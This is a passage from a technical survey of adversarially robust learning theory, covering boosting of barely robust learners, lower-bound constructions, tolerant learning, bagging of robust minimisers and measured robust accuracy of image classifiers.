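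Suppose there are three examples, a, b and c, and the first predictor is robustly right on a and b. Step 3 leaves a and b with about 30% of the weight each and c with 39%. The first predictor is now robustly right on only 61% of the weight, so the learner has to return a different one that is right on c. Suppose this second predictor is right on a and c. After the next reweighting, a has 28% of the weight and b and c have 36% each, so the third predictor must be right on b and c. Each example now gets at least two correct votes out of three at every perturbation. Without the reweighting, the learner could have returned the first predictor every time.

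The number of rounds comes from a short calculation. Let p be the share of the weight on which each predictor is robustly right, and write the factor in step 3 as e^(−2α), so that α = 1/8. If we leave out the rescaling, each round removes at least a fraction p(1 − e^(−2α)) of the total weight, and this is at least 2α(1 − α)p. After T rounds, the total is at most e^(−2α(1−α)pT). An example on which s of the T predictors are robustly right still has weight e^(−2αs)/n, which cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms gives

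s/T ≥ p(1 − α) − ln(n)/(2αT).

With p = 2/3, α = 1/8 and T above 48 ln n, the right-hand side is more than 2/3 − 1/12 − 1/12 = 1/2, so the vote is robustly correct on every training example.

For other values of p, the best choice of α produces a majority after slightly more than 2p ln(n)/(p − 1/2)² rounds. With 100,000 examples, this is about 550 rounds for p = 2/3, 1,400 for p = 0.6 and 117,000 for p = 0.51. At p = 1/2, the bound does not exceed one half for any number of rounds.

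The vote also has to work on new inputs. Here Blum and colleagues use a compression argument: the examples that α-Boost passed to the learner determine the whole vote, and there are few of them compared with n. If k of the n examples determine a predictor that is robustly right on all n, its robust risk is at most

(k ln n + ln(1/δ))/(n − k)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a learner that needs 100 examples per run, this bound is about 12.6% with ten million training examples and 1.6% with a hundred million. These are enormous samples for such a modest learner, but the bound does go to zero.

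α-Boost is still in use. Montasser applies it in 2026 to data that no predictor in the class fits perfectly. His algorithm first finds the largest part of the sample that some predictor fits robustly, and then boosts a learner with a robust risk of 1/3 on that part.

### Why the vote needs more than half

The adversary chooses one perturbation z, which every voter receives. If more than half the voters are robustly right on x, they all label z correctly, so the vote is correct for any z. If only 40% are robustly right, the other 60% might all be wrong at the same z. An equal vote can fail on x only if at least half the voters are wrong at one perturbation, so its robust risk is at most twice the average robust risk of its voters. Hanneke and Shaeiri use a bound of this kind, which is useless once that average reaches one half.

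If the voters have different weak points, however, far less individual robustness is enough. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, construct a class in which all predictors label a set of inputs positive, but each predictor labels some perturbations of them negative, and no two predictors share such a perturbation. With 100 inputs, one can pick three predictors that are each robustly right on at most one input. Their majority vote is robustly right on all 100, because at most one of the three is wrong at any point.

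Montasser and colleagues use this by running α-Boost on perturbed points instead of the original examples. They add every allowed perturbation of every training example to the data, then keep one point from each group that the available predictors do not distinguish. Each new predictor must be right on more than two thirds of the points by weight, but need not be right on all perturbations of any one example. When boosting ends, at least 5/9 of the predictors are right at each perturbed point.

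Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) turned this into an exact condition in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*. With two labels, some weighted vote is right at every perturbation of every training example if and only if, however the perturbed points are weighted, some available predictor is right on more than half the weight by a fixed margin. They also proved that this condition is strictly weaker than the one in *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale, 2021), where a predictor counts as right on an example only if it is right on all of that example's perturbations.

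With more than two labels, the correct label can win with less than half the votes, as long as it gets more than any other label. Abernethy and colleagues therefore require a predictor to be robustly right more often than an adversary can make it output a given wrong label, for every weighting of examples and wrong labels. With ten labels, being robustly right 30% of the time could be enough if an adversary can force each wrong label less than 30% of the time. Checking this takes a separate search for every wrong label. They also give a stricter version that takes one search per example and amounts to a robust risk below one half on every weighting of the training set.

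Zhang and colleagues describe their condition as the weakest that any boosting method can use. This is true of weighted votes, but cascades can succeed when the condition fails. In the earlier example with the inputs 0 (negative) and 3 (positive) and moves of up to 1, the predictor h₁ switches from negative to positive at 0.5 and h₂ labels everything negative. At both 0.8, which can only come from 0, and 2, which can only come from 3, h₁ outputs positive and h₂ outputs negative. No rule that uses only these outputs can be right at both points. The cascade of h₁ and h₂ is right at both because it also evaluates h₁ at the other points within 1 of the received input.

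### A class with a free label in the middle

A cascade makes progress with β far below one half because of the enlarged set. Theorem 6 of Blum and colleagues shows that robustness to U alone would not do. Its proof uses infinitely many triples of points. In each triple, x⁺ is at height 1, z is at height 0 and x⁻ is at height −1, on a vertical line. There are no other points in the space. An adversary may leave x⁺ alone or replace it with z, and may do the same with x⁻. If the input is z, the adversary may replace it with either outer point. (If the triples are far apart, these perturbation sets are simply balls of radius 1.)

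Every labelling in the class makes x⁺ positive and x⁻ negative in each triple, and the class contains every combination of labels for the z points.

A robustly realizable distribution never produces z, because an adversary could move it to either of two points with different labels. If the true label of z is positive, the distribution cannot produce x⁻ either, since moving x⁻ to z would change the true label, so only x⁺ is left. Similarly, if the true label of z is negative, only x⁻ is left. Each triple therefore has just one possible input, and a predictor is robustly correct on that input only if it gives z the same label as the input.

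A learner that ignores its data can label every x⁺ positive, every x⁻ negative, and each z by a fair coin flip. It has no natural error because it labels both outer points correctly. In each triple, the coin gives z the right label with probability 1/2, so on average the predictor is robustly correct on half the inputs.

No learner can do much better on triples it has not seen. Suppose the distribution is uniform over N triples, and fair coin flips determine the true middle labels. After m examples, the learner knows the middle labels of at most m triples. On any other triple, its label for z is wrong with probability 1/2, however it chose that label. With N = 10,000 and m = 100, the chance of a robust risk below 47% is less than one in a million. This chance is an average over the possible true labellings, so for at least one fixed labelling it is no higher. As N grows with m fixed, the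 robust risk converges in probability to one half. So no sample size guarantees a robust risk below one half on every distribution.

Blum and colleagues derive this half of the theorem from Montasser and colleagues' general result that the number of examples needed for robust learning grows at least in proportion to the robust shattering dimension. This dimension is the largest number of points z₁, …, z_k that meet two conditions. First, each z_i is a perturbation of two inputs, x_i⁺ and x_i⁻. Second, for every way of assigning positive and negative labels to the points, some labelling in the class gives every perturbation of x_i⁺ a positive label whenever z_i is assigned positive, and every perturbation of x_i⁻ a negative label whenever z_i is assigned negative. Here the middle points of any number of triples meet both conditions, so the dimension is infinite.

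Boosting cannot help the coin-flipping learner. On an unseen triple, every vote is a fair coin flip, independent of the true label, so the majority of any number of votes is too. A cascade gives no answer when it receives z. The possible originals include x⁺ and x⁻, which every coin-flipping predictor labels differently, so every abstaining classifier abstains.

The coin-flipping predictors are robust to U on about half the inputs, but someone who receives z can't tell which half the original input was in. If a predictor labels z positive, the label is right if the original was x⁺, but the attack has worked if it was x⁻. In contrast, someone who receives z can check stability over the enlarged set by testing whether the predictor gives x⁺, z and x⁻ the same label.

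### A slightly smaller radius and a finite class

Theorem 1 needs stability at the full radius 2γ to hold for every metric, and this example shows that 1.99γ is not enough. Suppose the triples are far apart, so that γ = 1. The ball of radius 1.99 around x⁺ contains x⁺ and z but not x⁻, just like the ball of radius 1. The coin-flipping predictors are therefore robust at radius 1.99 on about half the inputs, but the class is no easier to learn.

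The class is artificial in that one triple gives no information about any other. Nearby images in a real dataset usually have much in common, which a learner may be able to use. Theorem 6 rules out a general guarantee, but a booster that relies on robustness to U might still work on a particular dataset.

The class also has infinite VC dimension, as any such example must, because Montasser and colleagues proved that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable. With a finite number of triples, the difficulty reappears as a need for more data. Take a million triples, which gives a VC dimension of one million, and a uniform distribution over them. The best a learner can do is remember the triples it sees and guess on the rest. Its average robust risk after m examples is about

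½ e^(−m/1,000,000),

so it takes about 1.6 million examples to reach 10%. The coin-flipping learner needs no examples to be robust on half the inputs on average. In Theorem 1, by contrast, the total number of examples depends only on β, ε, δ and the number that the original learner needs. No such bound can hold for a learner that is merely robust to U on half the inputs, even if the class is finite.

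### From an average to a guarantee

The published proof of Theorem 6 has a gap. It shows that the coin-flipping predictor is robust on half the inputs on average over the coin flips. But a barely robust learner must reach robustness β in all but a fraction δ of runs, and its internal randomness counts as part of the run. If the distribution always produces the same input, a single coin flip determines whether the predictor is robust on all of the distribution or none of it, each with probability 1/2. The learner therefore fails the definition whenever δ is below 1/2.

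Letting the learner use its data fixes this. For each triple in the sample, the learner gives z the label of the sampled outer point. It flips a coin to label z only in the other triples. It still labels all outer points correctly, so its natural error is zero.

Suppose we want a robust region of probability at least 1/2 − t, for some small t. Let

τ = 2t²/ln(2/δ),

and call a triple common if its input has probability at least τ. There are at most 1/τ common triples, and m examples miss a given one with probability at most e^(−τm). The chance of missing any of them is therefore at most e^(−τm)/τ, which is δ/2 when

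m = ln(2/(τδ))/τ.

If the sample includes every common triple, each remaining coin determines robustness on inputs whose total probability is below τ. The flips are independent and each has a small effect, so their total effect is likely to be close to its average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it falls more than t below the average is at most e^(−2t²/V), where V is the sum of the squared probabilities of the unseen triples. Each unseen triple has probability below τ, and these probabilities sum to at most 1, so V is at most τ. The probability of a shortfall larger than t is therefore at most e^(−2t²/τ) = δ/2.

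The triples in the sample are all robust, and the robust share of the rest is at least 1/2 − t, so the whole robust region has probability at least 1/2 − t in all but a fraction δ of runs. About 7,600 examples are enough for a robust region of 45% with δ = 5%, whatever the distribution or the number of triples.

This reaches any fraction below one half but not one half itself, and no learner can do better. On a uniform distribution over a huge number of triples, a predictor with no natural error is almost equally likely to be robust on more than half the inputs as on less than half. It therefore falls short of 1/2 in almost half of all runs. Theorem 6 states β = 1/2 but should say "any β below 1/2". The threshold is still sharp for a learner with no natural error. Robustness to U on 51% of inputs can be boosted to nearly 100%, but robustness on 49% may be impossible to improve.

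### Too many natural errors

The same class shows how many natural errors boosting can tolerate when the partial robustness does hold against the enlarged set. The enlarged set of any point here is its whole triple, so a predictor is stable over the triple only if it gives all three points the same label.

Consider a learner with a parameter q between 0 and 1. If a triple is in its sample, the learner gives all three points the label from the sample. This is correct because the opposite outer point never occurs. For each triple not in the sample, the learner chooses at random between two treatments.

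| Labels for an unseen triple | Probability | Stable over the enlarged set? | Chance of a natural error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One random label for all three points | q | yes | 1/2 |
| Correct labels for x⁺ and x⁻, a coin flip for z | 1 − q | no | 0 |

On average, the predictor is stable over the enlarged set on at least a fraction q of inputs and has natural error at most q/2. As before, a sample that includes all the common triples keeps both quantities close to these averages, or better, in all but a fraction δ of runs. Choosing q slightly above β gives the learner a robust region of probability β with any natural error above β/2.

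Boosting cannot turn this partial robustness into strong robustness. The learner's choices on unseen triples are random, so they contain no information about the true labels, and a booster could generate them without calling the learner. Boosting this learner to strong robustness would therefore give a way to learn the class from examples alone, but no learner can guarantee a robust risk below one half for this class.

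β-RoBoost shows how the failure happens. Let q be 10%, so that the natural error is about 5%, and let the distribution cover so many triples that the sample hardly matters. Each round covers a tenth of the remaining inputs, with the wrong label on half of them. Later rounds cannot correct these labels. After 30 rounds, the cascade covers 96% of inputs and is wrong on 48%. If the adversary submits z on the other 4%, every abstaining classifier abstains, and the cascade's default label is wrong on about half of those too.

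### The limit at half of β

Below β/2, boosting always works. The proof of Theorem 1 bounds the robust risk of a cascade of T predictors by

ε′/β + (1 − β)^T,

where ε′ is the learner's natural error on each distribution it faces. If ε′ is below β/2, the first term is below 1/2. The second term shrinks towards zero, so enough rounds bring the sum below 1/2 as well. α-Boost can then reach any target by combining cascades, as in Corollary 2. The original learner must fail rarely enough that all T runs usually succeed.

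Corollary 2's limit of β/4 was lower because Theorem 1 assigns half the target robust risk to each of the two terms. Running the first layer of boosting for longer makes the second term negligible, so natural errors can account for nearly all of the target risk.

| β | Theorem 1, for a robust risk of 10% | Corollary 2, for any target | Upper limit, β/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.5% | 8.3% | 25% |
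| 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.17% | 0.5% |

Getting close to the limit takes many runs of the learner. With β = 10% and a natural error of 4%, a cascade of 30 predictors has a robust risk of at most 0.40 + 0.04, or 44%. α-Boost then needs about 3,900 such cascades for 100,000 training examples, or nearly 120,000 runs. With a natural error of 1.7%, the two layers of Corollary 2 need about 10,000 runs.

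A learner that guessed the labels in its robust region and made no mistakes elsewhere would have a natural error of β/2. With fewer errors, the labels the cascade relies on are right more often than wrong, and a vote can amplify that advantage. Neither argument covers a natural error of exactly β/2. The limit is the same for more than two labels, because a class can leave the extra labels unused, and a vote is correct whenever more than half the voters are right, however many labels there are.

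A learner above the limit may still boost well on a particular dataset, because a natural error at x does no harm if the abstaining classifier abstains on every perturbation of x. A later predictor can then supply the right answer. The class of triples is a worst case because every natural error is in the robust region, where the abstaining classifier never abstains.

Blum and colleagues left open whether a natural error of 1/3 is always low enough for boosting to a robust risk of 1/3. These arguments show that it is low enough when β is above 2/3, because 1/3 is then less than β/2, but not when β is below 2/3. In that case 1/3 is more than β/2, and the class of triples has a learner with these parameters but no learner with a robust risk of 1/3. For small β, the permitted natural error therefore has to shrink in proportion to β, and Corollary 2 is within a factor of three of the best possible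 condition.

It is also impossible in general to reduce a learner's natural error from 1/3 to a small ε while keeping β fixed, when β is below 2/3 and ε is below β/2. If it were possible for the class of triples, the improved learner would be under the limit, and boosting it would produce a strongly robust learner for a class that has none.

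## What other guarantees for larger perturbation sets carry over to smaller ones?

Theorem 1 of Blum and colleagues converts a learner's stability at radius 2γ into robustness at radius γ. Tolerant learning also involves a larger radius, but uses it to set the standard that the learner has to meet. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, introduced it for an adversary who can move an input by up to γ. The learner must do nearly as well against this adversary as the best predictor in some class H would do against moves of up to (1 + α)γ:

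R_γ(ĥ; D) ≤ min R_{(1+α)γ}(h; D) + ε, with the minimum over all h in H.

R_γ is the robust risk for balls of radius γ, and α > 0 is the tolerance. The motivation for allowing a tolerance is that nobody knows exactly how large a change to an input should leave its label unchanged. An experimenter who sets the limit for images at 0.031 could just as well have chosen 0.033.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, describe the work of Blum and colleagues as a related notion that corresponds to α = 1, but the two guarantees are quite different. In the earlier example, with inputs 0 (negative) and 3 (positive) and moves of up to 1, no predictor can be right at radius 2 on both inputs. The tolerant standard for α = 1 is therefore a robust risk of 1/2, which a predictor that always answers "negative" meets. Theorem 1 guarantees a robust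 risk near zero on the same distribution, but it requires the learner's own predictors to meet its stability condition at radius 2, which tolerant learning does not require.

### Training on random perturbations

Ashtiani and colleagues showed in 2022 that tolerance is enough to justify a simple method that practitioners already used in various forms.

1. Replace each training example with a random point within (1 + α)γ of it, and keep its label.
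2. Train an ordinary, non-robust learner on these points to get a predictor h.
3. Label a received input z by the majority label of h within αγ of z.

If an adversary moves x to a point z at most γ away, the small ball of radius αγ around z lies inside the large ball of radius (1 + α)γ around x. In ordinary p-dimensional space, the small ball makes up a share (α/(1 + α))^p of the large ball's volume. If h is wrong on less than (1/3)(α/(1 + α))^p of the large ball, it is wrong on less than a third of the small ball, so the majority label at z is correct. This holds for every such z, so a low enough average error over the large ball makes the majority label robust to any perturbation of size up to γ.

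However, the average error must be smaller than the target robust risk by a factor of 3(1 + 1/α)^p, and the number of examples grows by the same factor. For α = 1 and p = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, (1 + 1/α)^p is about 10^236.

Ashtiani and colleagues avoided this by boosting many ordinary predictors before smoothing their vote. Boosting reduces the error exponentially with the number of rounds, so the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the volume ratio. Up to further logarithmic factors, it is on the order of

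(d · p · log(1 + 1/α) + log(1/δ))/ε,

where d is the VC dimension of H. For the same digits and α = 1, p · log(1 + 1/α) is about 540.

The simple method can fail without tolerance. Suppose the inputs are −1 and 1 with different labels, an adversary can move them by any distance below 1, and the class contains all predictors that switch label at a single threshold. Only the threshold at exactly 0 is robust. Random perturbations almost surely leave a gap around 0, and an ordinary learner may put its threshold anywhere in that gap.

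### Robust minimisers and the limits of a class

Adversarial training more directly attempts robust empirical risk minimisation, which means searching the class for a predictor with the fewest robust errors on the training examples. In ordinary learning, minimising training errors works for every class of finite VC dimension. One example is the class of thresholds on a line, which label every number above the threshold positive and the rest negative. Thresholds can label any single number either way, but none can label a smaller number positive and a larger one negative, so the class has VC dimension 1.

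Minimising robust errors can fail even for classes of VC dimension 1. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that for some of these classes, no proper learner (one that must return a member of the class) can succeed, however much data it gets. Their guarantee, whose sample size may be exponential, covers all classes of finite VC dimension and so needs a learner that can return a predictor outside the class, such as a majority vote.

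*Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) shows the same failure for linear classifiers whose boundary passes within a fixed distance of the origin. It constructs perturbation sets for 3m inputs so that an adversary can fool every such classifier on at least m of them. For any choice of m inputs, some classifier is vulnerable only on those. The distribution is uniform over 2m of the inputs, so a classifier that is vulnerable only on the other m is perfect. But m examples are not enough to identify those inputs, and with probability at least 1/7 the learner's robust risk is above 1/8. These perturbation sets are artificial, and robust minimisation works for linear classifiers when the sets are balls of one fixed radius.

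With tolerance, a single run of a robust minimiser can be enough. Ashtiani and colleagues proved in 2025 that the learner can minimise robust errors at the larger radius and then smooth the result as in step 3 above. In the proof, they choose finitely many test points in each large ball, so that any predictor in the class that errs on a noticeable share of the ball also errs at a test point. The learner never needs to know these points. If an adversary can fool the smoothed predictor near x, the original predictor is wrong on more than half of some small ball, and therefore at some test point. Robust errors on k test points per input are much easier to control than errors on a whole ball, because the effective VC dimension rises only to about d log k.

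The smoothed predictor is usually outside the class but close to a member of it. Ashtiani and colleagues also proved that leaving the class is sometimes necessary. For balls of any radius, there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn, even with tolerance.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified an exception for regular classes, where every point lies in some ball of a fixed size on which the classifier's label is constant. Linear classifiers and classifiers with sufficiently smooth boundaries have this property. Any error then lies in a ball of errors, so smoothing is unnecessary. Their learner enlarges the perturbation sets by a random amount, up to the permitted tolerance, and returns a classifier that minimises robust training error for the enlarged sets. As the sets grow, the lowest achievable robust training error never falls and rises by at most 1 in total, so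 a slight change in radius makes little difference at most radii. Choosing the amount at random guards against picking a radius where it makes a large difference.

### Linear sample size without tolerance

In August 2026, Montasser removed the need for tolerance in these sample bounds. His majority vote uses bagging, a standard resampling technique. With n examples, it works as follows.

1. Pick a random number t between n/4 and n − 1.
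2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t.
3. Run a robust minimiser on them.
4. Repeat these steps N times and output the majority vote of the N predictors.

On any robustly realizable distribution, the vote has robust risk on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/n. The best earlier tolerant bound for balls had an additional term, d · p · log(1 + 1/α). The new bound does not depend on the tolerance α or the input dimension p, and it holds for the adversary's own radius.

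The proof starts with a weaker adversary, who must choose one perturbation φ(x) for every input x before the learner draws its sample. Learning against this adversary is ordinary learning with φ(x) in place of x. The VC dimension is still at most d, and the robust minimiser makes no errors on the perturbed training data because it is correct on every perturbation of every training example. Standard VC theory then bounds how often a predictor with no training errors is wrong at φ(x).

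Now let φ(x) be the perturbation that fools the largest share of the predictors that random samples would produce. This choice depends on the whole collection of possible predictors and not on the one that the learner ends up with, so the weaker adversary can make it in advance. It follows that an adversary can fool a share θ or more of the predictors at once on a fraction of at most

c · d/(θ²n)

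of inputs, for some constant c. With θ = 1/2, this bounds the robust risk of a vote over all these predictors. A single robust minimiser can still fail, because an adversary can tailor the perturbation to it.

Tolerant learning still has a computational advantage because the 2025 method runs the robust minimiser once, whereas bagging may need very many runs.

### A proof by counting

In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri gave a shorter proof of the same bound. Their method, binomial bagging, keeps each example with probability 1/2, trains a robust minimiser on the examples it keeps, and takes the majority vote over all possible subsets.

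Suppose some predictor in the class robustly fits m examples. We test the method on each example i using only the predictors trained without it. The test fails if at least half of these predictors are wrong at some perturbation z_i of example i. Let q be the number of failures.

Half of all subsets omit i, so if i is a failure, at least a quarter of all predictors are wrong at z_i. On average, a predictor is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of these q points, so at least 1/16 of the predictors must be wrong at q/5 or more of them.

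A class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on q points (for q at least d). Consider one pattern with at least q/5 wrong answers. A predictor trained on example i is right at z_i, so this pattern can come only from subsets that omit every example on which it is wrong. At most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets do so. Adding up over all the patterns gives

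1/16 ≤ (eq/d)^d · 2^(−q/5).

The right-hand side eventually shrinks exponentially as q grows, and the inequality is false once q reaches 60d. With d = 1 and q = 60, for example, the right-hand side is about 0.04.

So at most 60d of the examples are failures, however large m is. Since a left-out example is as good a test as a new input, the expected robust risk after training on m − 1 examples is at most 60d/m. With 10,000 examples and a class of VC dimension 10, this bound is 6%.

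### The number of runs

A vote over all 2^m subsets is impossible to compute, but a vote over a random selection of them approximates it. The number of subsets needed depends on the dual VC dimension d*, the largest number of predictors for which every combination of labels occurs at some input. Montasser's algorithm runs the robust minimiser on the order of d* + log(1/δ) times. For linear classifiers, d* is about as large as d, but it is 2^(d+1) − 1 for the classes used in Montasser's lower bound on the number of runs.

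That lower bound holds whatever the learner does with the predictors it gets. The construction behind it is easiest to see for d = 1 and d* = 3. Suppose the learner has called the robust minimiser twice and received the predictors f₁ and f₂. The class contains many others, including the correct one. There are two points, u and v, with these labels:

| Point | f₁ | f₂ | Every other predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
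| u | negative | positive | positive |
| v | negative | positive | negative |

The correct predictor gives u and v different labels, but f₁ and f₂ each give both points the same label, so no rule for combining f₁ and f₂ can distinguish u from v. The proof places many such pairs among the inputs, in random order, and makes the class so large that the minimiser is unlikely to return the correct predictor. In general, for any fixed number of examples, a learner that makes at most d* − 1 calls has a robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3 on some robustly realizable distribution.

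The number of runs in β-RoBoost does not depend on d or d*. This does not contradict Montasser's lower bound, which counts calls to a robust minimiser. β-RoBoost calls a barely robust learner, which does not have to find the predictor with the fewest robust errors in a class. Whether a robust minimiser or a barely robust learner is easier to obtain depends on the problem.

The equivalence between barely and strongly robust learning also does not require a finite VC dimension d, whereas the bagging bounds give no guarantee when d is infinite. Even when d is finite, the bagging bounds are for the worst-case perturbation set. Hanneke and Shaeiri point out that a particular class and perturbation set may need far fewer examples, and finding a simple formula for the number needed remains an open problem.

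### When no predictor is perfectly robust

Real data may contain inputs that no predictor in the class can classify robustly. In this situation, called the agnostic case, the learner aims for a robust risk close to R*, the lowest the class can achieve.

A 2019 reduction turns a learner for the perfectly robust case into an agnostic one. It boosts the learner on the largest part of the sample that some predictor fits robustly. The resulting majority vote makes no more robust errors on the sample than the best predictor in the class, and a compression argument extends this to new inputs. Ashtiani and colleagues (2022) and Montasser both use this reduction. One call to a robust minimiser finds the part of the sample to boost on, because the minimiser returns a predictor that is robustly correct on as many examples as possible.

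A barely robust learner's guarantee does not apply to a sample that no predictor fits robustly, so the learner cannot be used to find the part that some predictor does fit robustly. Trying every subset instead would take too long, because a sample of 100 examples has about 10^30 subsets. The equivalence of Blum and colleagues therefore extends to the agnostic case only with an inefficient algorithm.

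The reduction also loses some accuracy. Montasser's bound on the amount by which the robust risk exceeds R* is on the order of

√((d log²n + log(1/δ))/n).

Hanneke and Shaeiri improved this to the order of

√(R*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n,

which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Suppose d = 100, n is one million and R* = 1%. If we ignore the constants and the terms with δ, the excess is about 14% under the older bound and 0.11% under the new one.

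Hanneke and Shaeiri get this improvement by changing how votes are counted. In the agnostic case, a simple majority vote may have twice the robust risk of its average voter, so its risk could end up near 2R*. They instead record the share of voters that predict "positive" and use separate examples to learn how large this share must be for the final prediction to be positive.

A threshold can remove the factor of two. Suppose we pick the threshold at random between 0 and 1. If an adversary can fool at most 30% of the voters at once on some input, the combined predictor is vulnerable on that input for at most 30% of thresholds. Averaged over thresholds, its robust risk is therefore no higher than the voters' average robust risk, so at least one threshold does at least that well.

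### Uncertainty about the perturbation set

Tolerance handles uncertainty about the right radius by giving up part of that radius. *Robust Online Learning* offers a different solution when the learner knows only a finite list of candidate perturbation sets. Inputs arrive one at a time and need not come from any distribution. In each round, the adversary submits a perturbed input z, the learner labels it, and the adversary then reveals an original input x and its label. The paper assumes that some predictor in the class is robustly correct on all the revealed inputs.

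Suppose an algorithm makes at most L mistakes when it knows the true perturbation set. A learner that has only a list of k candidates can run one copy for each candidate and follow the majority. After each round, it discards the copies that were wrong, and when none remain, it brings them all back. Each mistake by the learner removes at least half the remaining copies, and the copy with the true perturbation set is wrong at most L times. The learner therefore makes at most (L + 1) log₂ k mistakes, or 4(L + 1) for 16 candidate radii.

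The enlarged perturbation set determines L because the adversary can submit an input z and choose between two possible originals after seeing the learner's answer. Suppose the class consists of thresholds between 0 and 100, inputs at or above the threshold are positive, and the adversary can move an input by up to 1. The adversary submits the midpoint z of the thresholds that are still possible. If the learner answers "positive", the adversary reveals z − 1 with a negative label, and otherwise z + 1 with a positive one. These two originals are in each other's enlarged sets. Each round causes a mistake and halves the range of possible thresholds. This can go on forever, so L is infinite even though the VC dimension is 1.

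A small tolerance makes L finite in this example. Suppose some threshold classifies every revealed input correctly even when that input is moved by up to 1.1, while the adversary still moves inputs by at most 1. A negative label now means that the threshold is above z + 0.1, and a positive label means that it is at most z − 0.1. If the learner always chooses the label that leaves the wider range of thresholds, each mistake at least halves the range and then removes a further 0.1. If the range starts 100 wide, the learner can make at most eight mistakes.

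## Do present training methods meet the condition?

Blum and colleagues tested β-RoBoost on two small problems, using linear classifiers. They also described a version for neural networks but did not test it. To protect against changes of size γ, one trains a network to resist changes of size 2γ, removes the training examples on which it is robust at 2γ, trains a second network on the rest, and so on. They suggested testing whether adversarial training makes enough progress in each round. Accuracy figures published since then are a fairly good guide to how networks would do in the first round, but a much weaker guide to later rounds.

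### Two rounds of linear classifiers

The 2022 experiments used a standard linear support vector machine (SVM) as the learner, which looks for a flat boundary with a wide margin on both sides. The adversary could change each input by a limited Euclidean distance, and a linear predictor's robustness to such changes is easy to check. One dataset was "two moons", a set of synthetic points in two interlocking crescents. The other was MNIST, where the task was to tell odd digits from even ones.

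| Data | Radius γ | Robust accuracy, one SVM | Robust accuracy, cascade of two SVMs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two moons | 0.1 | 84.78% | 89.86% |
| MNIST, odd or even | 0.5 | 73.9% | 80.05% |
| MNIST, odd or even | 1.0 | 48.1% | 70.12% |

The last row is the most interesting because a single SVM was robustly correct on fewer than half the images, and ordinary boosting has no guarantee at that accuracy.

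Blum and colleagues chose each radius to be smaller than the smallest distance between examples of different classes. This does not quite ensure robust realizability, which requires that distance to be more than 2γ.

### What the published script counts as a mistake

The paper includes Python code for the last row of the table. For each test image, the code computes a signed margin, which is the distance to the SVM's boundary, taken as negative if the image is on the wrong side. In the first round, it counts an image as right if the signed margin is at least 2γ and as a mistake if it is below −γ. It passes all other images to the second SVM, which must classify them with a signed margin of at least γ.

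On this reading of the code, the first round fails to count some mistakes. If γ = 1 and an image has a signed margin of −0.3, the adversary can push it 1 further from the boundary, to −1.3. Every image the adversary could have started from is then on the wrong side, so the first abstaining classifier gives the wrong answer and the cascade never consults the second. The adversary can do this to any image that the first SVM misclassifies. The script passes misclassified images with signed margins between −1 and 0 to the second SVM and may count them as right, which makes the 70.12% too high.

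The second round has a smaller flaw in the other direction, because the script counts some mistakes that no adversary could cause. It allows the adversary to move the full distance of 1 towards the second boundary, even when making the first classifier abstain uses up part of that distance. Suppose an image has a signed margin of 1.9 for the first SVM. To make the first classifier abstain, the adversary must bring this below 1, which takes a move of at least 0.9 towards the first boundary. If the two boundaries are perpendicular, the adversary can then move at most √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44, towards the second one.

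For the first round, the 70.12% is therefore an upper estimate, but the code alone does not show which flaw has the larger effect. Counting a mistake for every image that the first SVM misclassifies would give a safe lower estimate. An exact count would not be hard either, because only movements in the plane of the two SVMs' weight vectors matter.

The script also filters the same images it used to train the first SVM, although a comment in the code calls them a fresh sample. This may make the second SVM worse, but it does not bias the test, which uses separate images.

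### Robust accuracy at one radius and at two

When Blum and colleagues wrote their paper, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, was about 66% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on the much larger ImageNet. RobustBench measures robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of the models listed on RobustBench, gives 75.28% as the highest figure for CIFAR-10 when each pixel can change by up to 8/255. That network correctly classifies 93.6% of unperturbed images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 72.03% robust accuracy and 95.13% accuracy on unperturbed images, and an ImageNet network with 56.42% robust accuracy for changes of up to 4/255.

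The robust accuracies from 2026 are all above one half, the threshold for ordinary boosting by majority vote. But boosting works only if the learner's robust accuracy stays above one half when the training examples are reweighted towards those that earlier networks got wrong, and robust accuracy on the original test set does not show that.

A cascade for changes of 8/255 needs robustness at 16/255, where measured robustness is much lower. In *SDM* (2026), a strong attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a success rate of 57.28% at 8/255 and 92.93% at 16/255. An older network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020), trained against changes of 8/255, correctly classified 87% of unperturbed images, 53% at 8/255 and 18% at 16/255. This is close to the situation Blum and colleagues had in mind, where a network has reasonable natural accuracy and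 is robust to the enlarged set on a small fraction of inputs.

### Training at the larger radius

Training against larger changes increases robustness at 16/255 but lowers natural accuracy. In the 2020 experiments, enlarging the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 raised accuracy at 16/255 from 18% to 32%, while natural accuracy fell from 87% to 75%. More recent results with fast adversarial training, which saves time by using only a rough attack on each training image, are no better. In *SORA* (2026), a network trained this way at 16/255 had 67.66% natural accuracy and 27.12% accuracy under attack at that radius.

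Some fast methods fail completely at this radius. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), two of them kept natural accuracies of 69% and 75% but had 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The networks had learned to resist only the rough attack used in training. The paper's own method avoided this failure, with 58.43% natural and 25.89% robust accuracy.

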